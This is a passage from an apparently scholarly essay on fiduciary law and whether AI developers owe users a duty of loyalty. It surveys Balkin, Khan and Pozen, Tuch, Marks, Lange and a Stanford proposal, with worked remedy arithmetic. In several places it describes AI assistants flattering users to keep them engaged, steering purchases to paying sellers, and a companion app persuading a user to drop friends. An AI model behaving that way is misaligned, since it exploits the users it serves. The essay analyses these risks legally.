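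The last objection is the strongest. Miller's claim that the core of the duty is the same everywhere is weaker, given the differences that Easterbrook and Fischel list. He could reply that some of their examples, such as the bank and its borrower, aren't fiduciary relationships at all, but then the dispute is partly about which relationships count as fiduciary. The legal scholar James Edelman takes a position between them. He thinks the duty comes from a voluntary undertaking to act for someone else, which doesn't have to be part of an exchange. Miller accepts that fiduciaries have almost always agreed to take on the role, but doesn't think their agreement alone explains what they owe.

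The two sides can read the same judgment differently. In *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), two men had shared the costs and profits of a 20-year hotel lease that Salmon managed. Shortly before the lease expired, the owner offered Salmon a much larger project on the site, and he took it without telling Meinhard. New York's highest court ruled against Salmon by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a trustee must meet a standard "stricter than the morals of the market place", a line that critics of the contractual view often quote. Easterbrook and Fischel think the judges were disagreeing about what the original deal implied. The judge who wrote the dissent thought the two men had agreed to share only the one lease.

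### Trust between unequals

The philosopher Annette Baier criticised contract as a model for moral relationships in general. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), she defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". People have to accept this vulnerability because they can't look after everything they care about alone, and anyone in a position to help can also do harm.

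Contracts reduce the risk by stating exactly what each side must do and what happens if it doesn't. Baier considers them a fine invention for wary strangers of roughly equal power. But people can only write terms for events they imagine. When she lets a plumber into her basement, she doesn't make him promise not to plant explosives. She also can't list the methods he may use to clear the drain, because she isn't a plumber. She relies on his competence and his lack of ill will. *Trust*, a later lecture by Baier, makes belief in someone's goodwill and competence part of trust itself. Goodwill and competence correspond closely to what the duties of loyalty and care require.

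A contract also protects people only if they can enforce it. Baier observes that for much of history wives, servants and slaves had little power to make contracts or hold anyone to them. AI users are far better off, since they are mostly adults who can cancel a subscription. But a user with a claim worth at most $240 is not on an equal footing with a company that wrote all the terms.

Baier argues that trust has limits too. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has exceeded what the parents entrusted to him, even if he means well. A chatbot company could likewise let users down by taking charge of parts of their lives they never asked it to manage. Baier also warns that people can disguise abuse of their discretion as an honest mistake, so trust often lasts longer than it should.

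Her argument undermines the assumption that whatever a contract leaves out must be either unimportant or something the parties would have included given more time. It doesn't prove that the law should treat any particular company as a fiduciary. A homeowner whose plumber blew up her house could sue him for deliberately injuring her, whether or not he was a fiduciary.

### Long relationships and good faith

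Contract law can be broader than Baier describes. The American legal scholar Ian Macneil, who developed relational contract theory from the 1970s, described a range from one-off exchanges, such as a driver buying petrol with cash on a motorway she rarely uses, to continuing relationships, such as employment, franchises and long-term supply agreements. In continuing relationships, the parties expect to adjust their arrangements as they go, and they expect each other to be flexible and protect the relationship, whatever the written terms are. Baier also discusses franchises, citing an economist who found that franchise contracts are often vague about what the franchisee must do and that franchisors seldom terminate them. She treats such contracts as an exception, whereas Macneil considered them common.

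A year of daily conversations with a chatbot fits Macneil's theory better than it fits the petrol example. American courts haven't adopted the theory as a general rule, but English courts have used the idea. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court held that the Post Office's contracts with the people who ran its branches were relational and included an implied duty of good faith. The Post Office had held many of them responsible for losses shown by its faulty accounting software.

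The duty of good faith in American contracts requires less than loyalty does. *Market Street Associates v. Frey* (1991) concerned a tenant who asked its landlord to finance improvements. Under the lease, if the landlord refused to negotiate, the tenant could buy the property at a price by then well below its value. The tenant didn't mention this clause, and the landlord, who had apparently forgotten it, refused. The federal appeals court said that a party may profit from knowing more about the market, but may not deliberately exploit the other side's oversight about its rights under the contract. It sent the case back for a trial on whether the tenant had done so.

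The court placed good faith roughly halfway between a fiduciary duty and a duty not to commit fraud. A fiduciary in the tenant's position would have had to point out the clause. A chatbot company acting in good faith could probably recommend its own products if its terms allow it, even when a competitor's would suit the user better. A company with a duty of loyalty would need the user's informed consent to do this.

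### Can the parties waive the duty?

If fiduciary duties were only default terms, people could agree to remove them, and to a large extent they can. A client may hire a lawyer who has a conflict of interest, and someone who sets up a trust may allow the trustee to buy from it. But the person giving up the protection must know the important facts, and the fiduciary must still act fairly and in good faith. In *McNeil v. McNeil* (2002), Delaware's supreme court reviewed trustees' decisions even though the trust document barred any court from doing so. It reasoned that a trust without enforceable obligations is a trust "in name only".

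Easterbrook and Fischel claimed that people could vary all the rules of trust law in advance. Sitkoff, who shares their economic approach, says this is a mistake, but he doesn't think the mistake refutes the approach. The rules that nobody can waive protect people who probably wouldn't waive them if they understood the consequences. These rules also let outsiders know what they are dealing with when someone calls an arrangement a trust.

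Contract law also has rules that the parties can't waive, including good faith. In Delaware, the members of a limited liability company can eliminate fiduciary duties in their agreement, but not the contractual duty of good faith. So whether a duty can be waived doesn't distinguish the two kinds as clearly as Miller's side might like. The difference is larger for consumers, because standard wording that few people read can exclude a warranty, while consent to disloyalty requires real disclosure, and a line in the terms of service about "commercial partners" probably wouldn't be enough.

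A developer might also want to take on a fiduciary duty it doesn't already have. Delaware's supreme court has referred to "contractually adopted" fiduciary duties. Smith (2015) calls this notion incoherent in *Contractually Adopted Fiduciary Duty*. The opposite view is that people can promise each other almost anything, including loyalty. A user would need to know which view a court would take, because if her only right to loyalty came from the contract, the company could argue that the damages cap in the same contract applied.

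### Does there have to be any harm?

Someone who breaks a contract without causing a loss usually owes only a token sum. Similarly, a trustee who breaches the duty of care by investing carelessly has nothing to repay if the investments did well. But Frankel notes in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law* that disgorgement, a remedy for breaches of loyalty, doesn't depend on a loss.

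The English case *Boardman v Phipps* (1966) applied fiduciary duty strictly. A trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries used information they had obtained while representing the trust to buy control of a company in which the trust held shares. They reorganised the company, and both they and the trust made a lot of money. The House of Lords, then the highest court, still made them give up their profit because they hadn't obtained proper consent, though it allowed them generous payment for their work.

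Economists can explain this strictness by pointing out that disloyalty is hard to detect. Proving that a trustee had a conflict of interest is much easier than proving that it changed her decision, so the law treats the conflict itself as a breach. Miller's explanation is that the power was never the fiduciary's to use for herself. The two explanations usually lead to the same result, but they would differ over a conflict that everyone could see and that left the beneficiary better off. Economists would find little to deter in such a case, while Miller would still consider it a wrong.

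### Damages or disgorgement

Suppose a shopping assistant steers a user to a seller that pays the developer $8. The user pays $3 more than an equally good product costs elsewhere. If she could always detect this and sue for damages, the developer would pay her $3 and keep $5. Under disgorgement, the developer would have to give up the whole $8.

Under Easterbrook and Fischel's approach, the developer and the user might agree to allow the steering if bargaining took no time or money. The developer gains more than the user loses, so they could share the $5 difference. For example, the developer could offer her $4, which would leave her $1 better off and the developer $4 better off. But under a damages rule, the developer would do better to say nothing, pay her $3 in damages and keep $5. If it always had to give up the full $8, it would gain only by asking her first. Sitkoff therefore defends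 disgorgement as a way to make fiduciaries disclose their conflicts and bargain over them, which fits the contractual view better than it appears to.

Courts also order disgorgement outside fiduciary law. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer had agreed to submit his writings for review but published a book without doing so. The government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information, yet the Supreme Court made him give up his earnings from it. Easterbrook and Fischel call this a pure contract case, although the Court also stressed that he had held a position of trust. They add that courts seldom take profits from some fiduciaries, such as company directors. Even so, disgorgement is a standard remedy for disloyalty but rare for breach of contract.

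Users won't detect every breach, and then the choice of remedy makes less difference.

| Breaches detected | Developer's expected gain if it pays damages | Developer's expected gain if it gives up its profit |
|---|---|---|
| All | $5.00 | $0 |
| Half | $6.50 | $4.00 |
| One in ten | $7.70 | $7.20 |

If users detect one breach in ten, damages reduce the developer's expected gain by 30 cents and disgorgement by 80 cents. Neither would deter a developer that cared only about money. Such a developer would have no reason to offer the user $4 for her consent, because even under disgorgement, buying consent is more profitable than breaching only if the chance of detection is above one half.

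The law could raise the penalty to make up for undetected breaches. Easterbrook and Fischel discuss a thief who steals $100 and gets caught one time in three. He would have to pay $300 each time he was caught before theft stopped being profitable. By the same arithmetic, the developer would have to pay $80 for each detected breach. Sitkoff notes that American courts can now award punitive damages, which go beyond any loss or profit, against fiduciaries who commit serious breaches. The alternative is to detect more breaches, for example by giving auditors access to the developer's records. Raising detection from one in ten to one in two would cut the developer's expected gain by $1.20, even if it paid only damages. Switching from damages to disgorgement, with detection still at one in ten, would cut it by 50 cents.

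## Can a technology company be its users' fiduciary?

Disgorgement for disloyalty can only help a user if the company owes her a fiduciary duty. Technology companies don't fall into any established category of fiduciary, such as trustees, lawyers and company directors. Some legal scholars have argued for 25 years that certain technology companies should count as fiduciaries. They first based the argument on the personal data these companies collect, and more recently on the advice and companionship their AI products offer.

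### Personal information as a thing entrusted

The Canadian legal scholar Ian Kerr wrote in 2001 that some relationships between online services and their users "display all of the constituent elements of a fiduciary relationship". Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, reached a similar conclusion in *The Digital Person* (2004). He writes on the website of his training company, TeachPrivacy, that he hadn't known of Kerr's article and was thinking of Cardozo's line about the morals of the market place. Solove wanted judges and legislators to develop the ideas behind fiduciary law for a new purpose.

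Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, popularized the idea as "information fiduciaries". In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, Balkin (2014) starts with a fiduciary who manages someone else's property, then supposes that the property is information. Doctors, lawyers and accountants are already fiduciaries of this kind. Patients can sue a doctor who uses their medical secrets against them, even if the doctor never promised not to. An online company that is not a fiduciary owes its users only what its terms and general law require, and it can usually change the terms.

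Balkin developed the argument in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). Clients depend on a professional's skill and can't observe how she uses what they tell her, but she encourages them to trust her anyway. Balkin thinks many online companies have put their users in the same position. The companies invite trust while keeping their operations secret, and users can't predict how a company will use their information.

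Jack Balkin argued that a company's duties should depend on the service it provides and the dependence it encourages. He didn't propose to hold Google to the same duties as a psychotherapist. Size alone wouldn't make a company an information fiduciary, and a small company could be one.

Balkin also argued that if online companies were fiduciaries, the government could restrict their use of personal data without violating the First Amendment. A doctor, who is a fiduciary, generally has no First Amendment right to talk about a patient's illness, though a stranger who learned about it might. This advantage of the fiduciary model now looks doubtful because, in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection.

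In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act, which would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services. Its duty of loyalty was much narrower than a trustee's. It would have barred a company from using someone's data to benefit itself at that person's expense only if this would foreseeably cause the person material physical or financial harm, or if a reasonable user would find it unexpected and highly offensive. A New York privacy bill introduced in 2019 followed the same general model, but neither bill passed.

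India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 uses the term "data fiduciary" for anyone who decides why and how to process personal data, whom European law calls a "controller". The act requires data fiduciaries to protect the data and, in most cases, to get consent, but it doesn't impose a general duty to put users' interests first.

### Duties to shareholders

The idea's best-known critics are Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, agree with Balkin that online platforms cause harms that call for new law, but doubt that fiduciary duties are the right response. Pozen (2019), in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, calls the proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair".

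Khan and Pozen's main example is Facebook, whose directors already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. Addictive design, divisive posts and weak privacy can all increase profits, so a company loyal to its users would often have to make less money. Khan and Pozen feared that directors would have to breach one duty to comply with the other. They thought the likely solution was to dilute the duty to users until it no longer threatened profits.

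Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that critics of Balkin's proposal misread corporate law. Under the proposal, the company would owe the duty to users, while its directors owe the duty to shareholders, so nobody would owe both. Directors must also pursue profit within the law. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, a director who knowingly causes the company to break the law is disloyal to it, even if the company profits.

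A company's directors are free to break a voluntary pledge if doing so would make the company $400 million better off, but they are not free to breach a legal duty to its users for the same gain.

Shareholders would also struggle to sue directors for being too generous to users, because courts rarely second-guess business decisions. Tuch cites the view that *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919) is the only case outside corporate takeovers in which a court faulted directors for failing to maximise profit. Henry Ford had weakened his own defence by testifying that the company existed to do good for everybody and only "incidentally to make money".

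Some financial companies already owe fiduciary duties to customers while their directors owe duties to shareholders. Goldman Sachs, a Delaware corporation, manages more than $1 trillion of customers' assets and owes those customers fiduciary duties. According to Tuch, neither the courts nor the banks have suggested that directors' duties to shareholders weaken the duties to customers. Serwin, Richards and colleagues go further in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, arguing that Delaware fiduciary law already contains a duty of loyalty concerning data.

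Tuch is right that the two duties are legally compatible, but a company could obey the clear parts of its duty to users and still resolve every doubt in favour of its shareholders. In a 2020 interview with Fitch, Pozen said that shareholders' interests would continue to prevail unless a reform gave directors "no legal choice". A broad duty leaves them many choices. For example, if a company's lawyers advise that a more addictive design is probably lawful, the directors can approve it in good faith because it will make money.

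### Business models and consent

Khan and Pozen object to Facebook's business model on grounds independent of corporate law. Facebook earns money from advertisers, who pay more when the company knows more about its users. In *Symposium*, a summary of their argument, they say the company will have little reason to put users first while advertisers are its only paying customers. They think fiduciary law can't accommodate a business whose income depends on acting against the people it serves.

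Tuch answers that the temptation to exploit people is often the reason to impose a fiduciary duty. He adds that users, like lawyers' clients, could give informed consent to many conflicts of interest.

Users' consent is a weak defense of Facebook's data practices. Khan and Pozen cite surveys in which more than two thirds of its users didn't know that it collected data to classify their interests and traits, so they couldn't have given informed consent to it. A fiduciary duty would change very little if the law accepted a click on a button as consent, but Facebook might lose much of its advertising income if the law required users to understand what they were agreeing to.

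Tuch accepts that a strict duty could force companies to change how they make money, and thinks the change might be desirable. Balkin seems to have moved in this direction. Early supporters presented the idea as a light form of regulation, and his collaborator Jonathan Zittrain said it would protect consumers "without the need for heavy-handed government intervention". But in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin writes that the model "will transform existing business models".

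AI companies that sell subscriptions have a milder version of the problem, because the user is also the customer. They still benefit from keeping her subscribed, whether or not the product is good for her. A company that funded a free chatbot through advertising would be in much the same position as Facebook.

### Vagueness

Khan and Pozen also object that nobody has explained what the duty requires. If a company doesn't have to put its users above everyone else, they write, "it is unclear what work the concept is supposed to be doing". Tuch concedes that supporters of the concept need to be more specific about how far the duties extend and how strict they are.

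The privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog take this criticism seriously, acknowledging in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) that earlier scholarship had not adequately answered it. Their version of the duty mainly prohibits companies from designing digital tools or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The duty extends only as far as people have exposed themselves to the company. A map app that tracks a user's movements would have to be loyal in how it used her location, but it would have no duty to manage her pension.

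A prohibition is easier to follow than a duty to make users' lives better. It would clearly rule out selling a user's location to a man who is stalking her. It is less clear whether it would rule out sending her past a restaurant that pays for the traffic if the detour adds only a minute. But judges decide such questions about trustees and lawyers, so vagueness is a reason to define the duty more carefully rather than abandon it.

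### Displacing stronger rules

Khan and Pozen worry most that a fiduciary law would replace better ones. They trace many of Facebook's harms to its market dominance and its business model. A duty of loyalty would leave the company just as dominant and encourage people to think of it as a loyal steward of their data. They would rather treat the largest platforms like public infrastructure and data collection like pollution. Legislators could then prohibit some lines of business, or tax companies for the data they collect.

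In 2016, Balkin and Zittrain suggested an early version of the proposal, a "grand bargain" in which companies could choose to become information fiduciaries and a federal law would then override many of the state privacy laws that applied to them. Pozen considered this a bad deal for the public because states had done much of the work of protecting privacy. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also expressed interest in the fiduciary idea, and Pozen thought this should worry anyone who hoped to break up the company.

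Balkin's 2020 version would require much more. To qualify for section 230 protection, platforms would have to accept fiduciary duties, work with compatible services from other companies, and let regulators inspect their algorithms. Balkin says the fiduciary model is no substitute for competition law, but warns that competition policy alone could make some privacy problems worse.

Pozen agrees that a government could combine the two approaches, but doubts that it would. Congress has never enacted the fiduciary model, so nobody knows whether it would have displaced anything. The danger would be greatest if a federal AI law created a vague duty of loyalty and overrode more specific state laws.

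### Are AI assistants different?

Khan and Pozen also reject the comparison between platforms and professionals. Doctors and lawyers need private information to advise individuals well. Facebook provides access to a communications network, which it could do while collecting far less data.

This argument is much weaker against a chatbot. Someone who asks about a rash or a divorce gets an individual answer, and has to describe the rash or the marriage to get a good one. OpenAI and Anthropic have both introduced features that analyse a user's medical records. The legal scholar Nita Farahany, whom Solove quotes, says that your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you but ChatGPT doesn't. Solove thinks companies that offer such services should be information fiduciaries.

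*AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, April 2026) makes the fullest legal argument for treating AI differently from digital platforms. Marks accepts that fiduciary law was a poor fit for platforms, because they had no defined purpose, their users didn't meaningfully delegate anything to them, and those users weren't vulnerable in the way people are when they trust an adviser. But companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, and Marks argues that these products cultivate the features that platforms lacked.

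In his view, a court should examine how a company markets and designs the product, how the product presents itself in conversation, and how people actually rely on it. Cases range from products that companies deliberately sell for roles fiduciaries traditionally fill to products that users treat as authorities even though they were never presented that way. The duty would cover only the role the system took on. A company that offers a therapy chatbot wouldn't owe its users everything a human therapist owes a patient, and it wouldn't become a fiduciary to the users of its other products.

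Marks's most unusual claim is that a model's own words can create a fiduciary duty. Suppose a homework app tells a 15-year-old that she can confide in it and that it will always look out for her. Marks would count this towards a fiduciary relationship even if the company had never advertised anything similar. Courts may be willing to hold companies to what their chatbots say. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, although that case concerned a careless misstatement rather than a duty of loyalty.

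Chatbots tend to agree with people, so a determined user could get one to promise her almost anything. A court would have to decide whether she could reasonably rely on the promise, and it would probably find that she could not if she had coaxed the model into making it.

In *From Information Fiduciaries to AI*, Unver (2025) is less optimistic about this trust. He argues that people increasingly over-rely on AI while moving further away from traditional fiduciary relationships. He criticises the EU's AI Act for promoting trustworthy AI in a way that could encourage misplaced trust, and proposes stronger individual rights instead.

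### An undertaking made by design

Many theorists, like Edelman, hold that a fiduciary duty arises when someone undertakes to act for someone else. AI developers' terms of service contain no such undertaking to users. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Lange (2026) argues that developers give this undertaking through the design of their products.

Lange begins with the developer's control over how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes in a troubling conversation, all of which the developer can later revise. Users can't inspect the training data or check whose interests the system serves. Over months, they also come to rely on it more as they share information and adapt it to their needs.

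Control of this sort isn't enough to make someone a fiduciary, since employers have it over their employees and are not their fiduciaries. Lange distinguishes AI developers from employers because an assistant built for advice, support or companionship presents itself as acting for the user. It expresses attention and concern in every conversation, which is how the developer invites the user to rely on its continuing judgement.

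He names three signs of a strong undertaking: what the company built the assistant for, how much personal disclosure it invites, and how long it expects people to keep using it. Once the undertaking is strong enough, the developer owes the full set of fiduciary duties, which become more demanding as the three signs grow stronger.

Many businesses train their staff to be warm without promising to put customers first. A hotel receptionist who remembers a guest's name has not undertaken to find her the cheapest room in town. Lange could reply that the guest hasn't spent months telling the receptionist about her marriage. That is a good reply for companion apps, but it relies more on what users disclose than on the apps' friendly design.

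Miller's theory is harder to satisfy because it requires authority over another person's interests, not just influence. An AI agent that spends a user's money exercises a power that belongs to her. A companion app may affect her mood and friendships, but it doesn't exercise legal power on her behalf, so its developer is probably not a fiduciary under Miller's definition, even if she becomes deeply attached to the app.

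The law does sometimes protect people from influence alone. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman joined a religious order and gave nearly all her property to its head, the lady superior. The English Court of Appeal held that the superior's position and the order's rules of obedience had influenced her so strongly that she could have challenged the gifts, but that she had waited too long to claim. The court applied the doctrine of undue influence, which is closely related to fiduciary law but does not impose a general duty of loyalty.

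Lange focuses mainly on how developers should organise themselves, not on what a user could win in court. He makes a good case that some developers morally owe their users loyalty. A judge would need further reasons to turn that obligation into a legal one.

### Courts or legislation?

Marks thinks judges already have reasons to treat AI companies as their users' fiduciaries. American courts can find that a relationship is fiduciary because of its facts, even if it isn't a type they have already recognized, and Marks says they can do this for AI without new legislation.

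A case Tuch discusses shows how it can happen. Goldman Sachs managed the first public sale of shares in eToys, an online toy shop. eToys later went bankrupt, and its creditors claimed on its behalf that Goldman had advised the company to price the shares too low so that Goldman's other clients could profit. In 2005, New York's highest court allowed the fiduciary claim to proceed. The contract for the share sale didn't by itself make Goldman a fiduciary, but the court said Goldman's role as an expert adviser might have created a relationship of greater trust.

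In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel or buying goods. They look to the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of someone else, known as the principal. Software can't be an agent in this legal sense, because the law treats it as a tool of the person using it. They also think courts are unlikely to treat the developer or deployer as the user's agent, because the user, as principal, would have to control what that company does.

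They therefore want Congress to create the duty. It would apply only when an AI agent acts with authority that a user has delegated to it, and would cover only the delegated task. Their model is a 1974 law on employee benefits, under which a company is a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. They would begin with fields such as healthcare and finance, where many professionals already owe fiduciary duties.

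In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law to analyse the same systems. He finds the same agency problem that arises with human experts, but doubts that incentives, monitoring and penalties will work as well on systems that act very quickly and make decisions people can't interpret. If he is right, calling the company an agent would establish who is responsible but wouldn't make disloyalty much easier to detect.

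The Stanford argument doesn't rule out what Marks proposes. A principal's control can consist of a right to give instructions, so an investor who lets a broker choose the shares is still a principal. Agency is only one kind of fiduciary relationship. The beneficiaries of a trust don't usually control the trustee, and eToys didn't need to show that it controlled Goldman.

But courts have shown little sign of treating technology companies as their users' fiduciaries. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties*, an essay on Balkin's proposal, pointed out that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary under the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. Since then, no American court appears to have ruled on a claim that a chatbot company breached a fiduciary duty to a user.

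Plaintiffs have mostly relied on claims other than breach of fiduciary duty. In one suit, described in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, a business owner says that ChatGPT gave her faulty confidentiality agreements, which left her intellectual property vulnerable. She alleges misrepresentation, violations of consumer law and breach of a contract that the chatbot attempted to sign. The article mentions no fiduciary claim, although a human lawyer who drafted the agreements would have owed her a fiduciary duty. Rulings so far have often concerned preliminary questions. In a suit over a death linked to ChatGPT, for example, Courthouse News reports that a federal judge had to decide whether to stop or delay the case because of a similar one in state court.

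A judge can recognise a new duty without waiting for Congress, but only if someone brings a suitable case. That is a serious obstacle when users lose only a few dollars each and often can't see that an agent has steered them towards a worse deal. Courts in different states could also disagree. Legislators could say in advance which products the duty covers and give a regulator the power to investigate. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, proposed in June 2026 and still a discussion draft in August, would prohibit behaviour that benefits an agent's provider "to the detriment of the user".

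A court may therefore be the first to recognise the duty, probably in an extreme case, but a statute is more likely to give companies rules they can follow before they harm anyone.

### A coding tool, a general assistant and a companion app

The theories disagree about which products should create fiduciary duties. The table applies each of them to three common types.

| Product | Lange: undertaking through design | Marks: marketing, self-presentation and reliance | Genasci Smith and colleagues: delegated authority |
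|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool for occasional use | Probably not | Probably not, if the company sells it as a tool | Only if it acts for the user, for example by buying server space |
| General assistant used for months | Yes | Depends on what it claims to be and how people rely on it | Only for tasks it carries out on the user's behalf |
| Companion app | Yes, with demanding duties | Probably | Generally not, because it talks but doesn't act for the user |

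The coding tool is the easiest case. A programmer pastes in an error message, receives a correction and tests it. She reveals little about herself and can easily switch to another tool. Contract and consumer law suit this relationship fairly well. The relationship changes if she gives the tool her company's credit card and it rents servers from the developer's own cloud business at twice the normal price. She has then delegated a purchasing decision to a system whose developer profits when she overpays.

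The general assistant is harder to classify because people use it for many things. Suppose a man has used one for eight months to plan meals, write emails, understand his father's dementia and decide whether to sell his flat. It remembers his earlier conversations and follows instructions he has written for it. Lange thinks the duty clearly covers an assistant used this way. Marks would want to know more, since the man may have given the assistant an authority that neither it nor the company claimed. If the duty depends on what the assistant took on, it might cover the advice about the flat but not the recipes.

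Lange's approach could give one company hundreds of millions of beneficiaries, some with conflicting interests. A landlord and her tenant, for example, might ask the same assistant about the same lease. A law firm normally couldn't advise both in a dispute. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work. The problem is manageable if loyalty means that the company may not exploit either user for its own gain, and the assistant can keep their conversations separate, but it is much harder if the company must do its best for each user against the other.

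The theories disagree most about the companion app. The woman who talks to a model every evening has probably revealed more to it than the other two users have to theirs, and the company makes money from her attachment. The Stanford proposal would protect her only when the app acts on her behalf, such as by shopping for her. That limit makes sense for a law about transactions, but it can't be a complete account of when users need loyalty, because it would not protect her if the app persuaded her to stop seeing her friends.

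It also matters which company owes the duty. A companion app may come from a small deployer that uses a large developer's model. Marks places the duty on the deployer, which offered the product to the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues would place it on both companies. Lange assigns each duty to whoever controls the relevant decision. That seems fairer, because the deployer may have no power to stop the developer from withdrawing the model after ten days.

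Fiduciary law can also apply to companies that don't deal with users directly. Solove points to *Hammonds v. Aetna* (1965), in which a court held that an insurer could be liable for inducing a doctor to breach a patient's confidentiality. A developer that knowingly helped a deployer betray its users might be liable on the same principle, even if the developer owed those users no fiduciary duty itself.

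### Disclaimers

A company that doesn't want to be a fiduciary will say so in its terms. Marks thinks standard terms shouldn't be enough to avoid the duty, because they would let the company profit from the trust it cultivates while refusing the responsibility. Lange similarly argues that courts can recognise a fiduciary undertaking even when the contract denies it.

However, a company could use a disclaimer either to waive an existing duty, which normally requires informed consent, or as evidence that it never took on the duty. The second use is harder to dismiss because Marks himself makes the duty depend on what users reasonably expect.

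Where and how the company says it therefore matters a lot. A sentence deep in the terms of service will hardly change what anyone expects. If a chatbot says during a medical conversation that it is not a doctor, and that the company earns a commission on the clinic it recommends, the user gets that information when she needs it. But a companion app that describes itself every evening as the user's devoted friend can't undo that impression with a small notice at the bottom of the screen.

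Investment banks have already shown how companies would react. Tuch notes that since the eToys case, banks have routinely tried to disclaim fiduciary duties in their agreements for share sales. Chatbot users, unlike companies that sell shares, usually don't have lawyers who can explain such a clause. An AI company could also reduce its exposure by removing long-term memory or training the model to sound less like a friend. Some users would lose features they value, but others would be less likely to depend on a company that doesn't intend to put them first.

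*Who Does Your AI Work For* (Erickson, 2026) instead proposes designing conversational agents as fiduciaries from the beginning. A company that did this would have less need for a disclaimer, because its product would give users the loyalty it leads them to expect.

### Models that users run themselves

Some developers publish their models' weights, so people can run the models on their own computers. Lange leaves open whether the original developer, the person running the model or nobody would owe the duties in that case.

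The argument for a continuing fiduciary duty is weak if the model runs entirely on the user's computer, because the developer doesn't receive her conversations and can't change or withdraw her copy. Under Balkin's theory, the developer has no duty either, since she hasn't entrusted it with any information. She may still be vulnerable to decisions the developer made earlier, for example if it secretly trained the model to recommend the company's own products. The law on deception or defective products would fit that wrong better than a continuing duty to look after her interests.

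The result changes if another company runs the same model as an online service. That company can see what users write, adjust the model's instructions and decide how long to keep it available. If it also sells the service as a therapist or a personal adviser, it could be a fiduciary even though it had no part in training the model.

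## What would a duty of loyalty require of an AI developer?

Even if the law recognised a duty of loyalty to users, a developer's staff would need to know what to do differently. Lange and the Stanford researchers have each turned the duty into a list of measures. Lange's mostly covers how a company should organise itself, and the Stanford list covers what a company's AI agents may do with users' money and data.

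### Lange's four duties

Lange argues that a developer owes its users duties of candour and good faith as well as loyalty and care. Candour requires the developer to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves. Good faith, which is stricter here than in contract law, limits the purposes for which the developer may change the product. Some scholars treat good faith as part of loyalty, but Lange thinks the practical measures would be the same either way.

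| Duty | Risk to the user | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | The assistant's answers aim to keep her using it | Separate the staff who answer for engagement from those who shape the assistant's behaviour; let outsiders review its training; record the reasons for decisions |
| Care | Harm builds up too slowly for her to notice | Monitor users as a group; plan in advance how to respond; let independent reviewers check the monitoring |
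| Candour | The assistant promises more than the company will sustain, or changes without warning | Make the assistant promise less; give notice, reasons and time to adjust; preserve users' past conversations |
| Good faith | The company remakes the assistant on grounds she never authorised | Review major changes and record the reasons; offer a choice where possible; involve established users |

The duty of care includes a duty to investigate. A user who becomes delusional over months of conversation may see nothing wrong with any single exchange, but the developer could notice the pattern across many users. Lange holds that a developer breaches its duty if it could detect such a pattern but doesn't look, even if it couldn't have prevented the harm. If the developer says that monitoring would cost too much, independent reviewers should be able to examine its cost estimates and publish their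 findings.

The duty of candour applies from the first conversation. A companion app may express lasting devotion even though its developer has made no commitment to keep the character, or even the app, available. Lange calls this misrepresentation, whatever the developer intended.

His clearest evidence on sudden changes is a 2024 study by De Freitas and colleagues. It examined Replika, a companion app that removed erotic role-play in February 2023 without announcing the change. In a survey, active users rated their bond with the app as closer than their bond with their closest human friend. After the update, the share of posts about mental health in the app's user community rose roughly fivefold. This increase shows that a product change can hurt people in a way that a refund wouldn't repair, though it doesn't show how many users were hurt, because people who post about an app aren't typical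 of everyone who uses it.

### Eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop

A fiduciary with a conflict of interest must eliminate it if she can. If she can't, she must neutralise it so that it doesn't affect her judgement. If that is also impossible, she must stop the activity. Suppose a developer earns commission from some of the hotels its assistant recommends. It could eliminate the conflict by refusing commission. It could try to neutralise it by making sure that neither the model nor the people who train it know which hotels pay. If the payments influenced the recommendations anyway, it would have to stop recommending hotels.

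Lange's measures for loyalty, such as separate teams, are all ways to neutralise a conflict over engagement. A developer profits when people keep using its assistant, and they may keep using it because it flatters them. Lange thinks this conflict is harder to neutralise than a financial adviser's. An adviser's firm can change how it pays her without changing what she knows about pensions, but an assistant's judgement comes from its training. If the training rewards whatever brings users back, the developer's interest already affects how the assistant answers, and current methods struggle to separate that interest from the assistant's judgement. Where they can't, Lange says the conflicted activity must cease. It is unclear whether this means withdrawing the assistant or only no longer training it on engagement, a much smaller sacrifice.

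His argument applies only to some kinds of training. A signal that tracks real benefit, such as whether a student later passes the exam, creates no conflict. Users' ratings are an imperfect guide to their interests, so relying on them is at first a problem of care. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the ratings are misleading and does nothing because correcting for this would reduce engagement. Training on figures tied to retention or revenue creates a conflict from the start. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these signals a developer uses.

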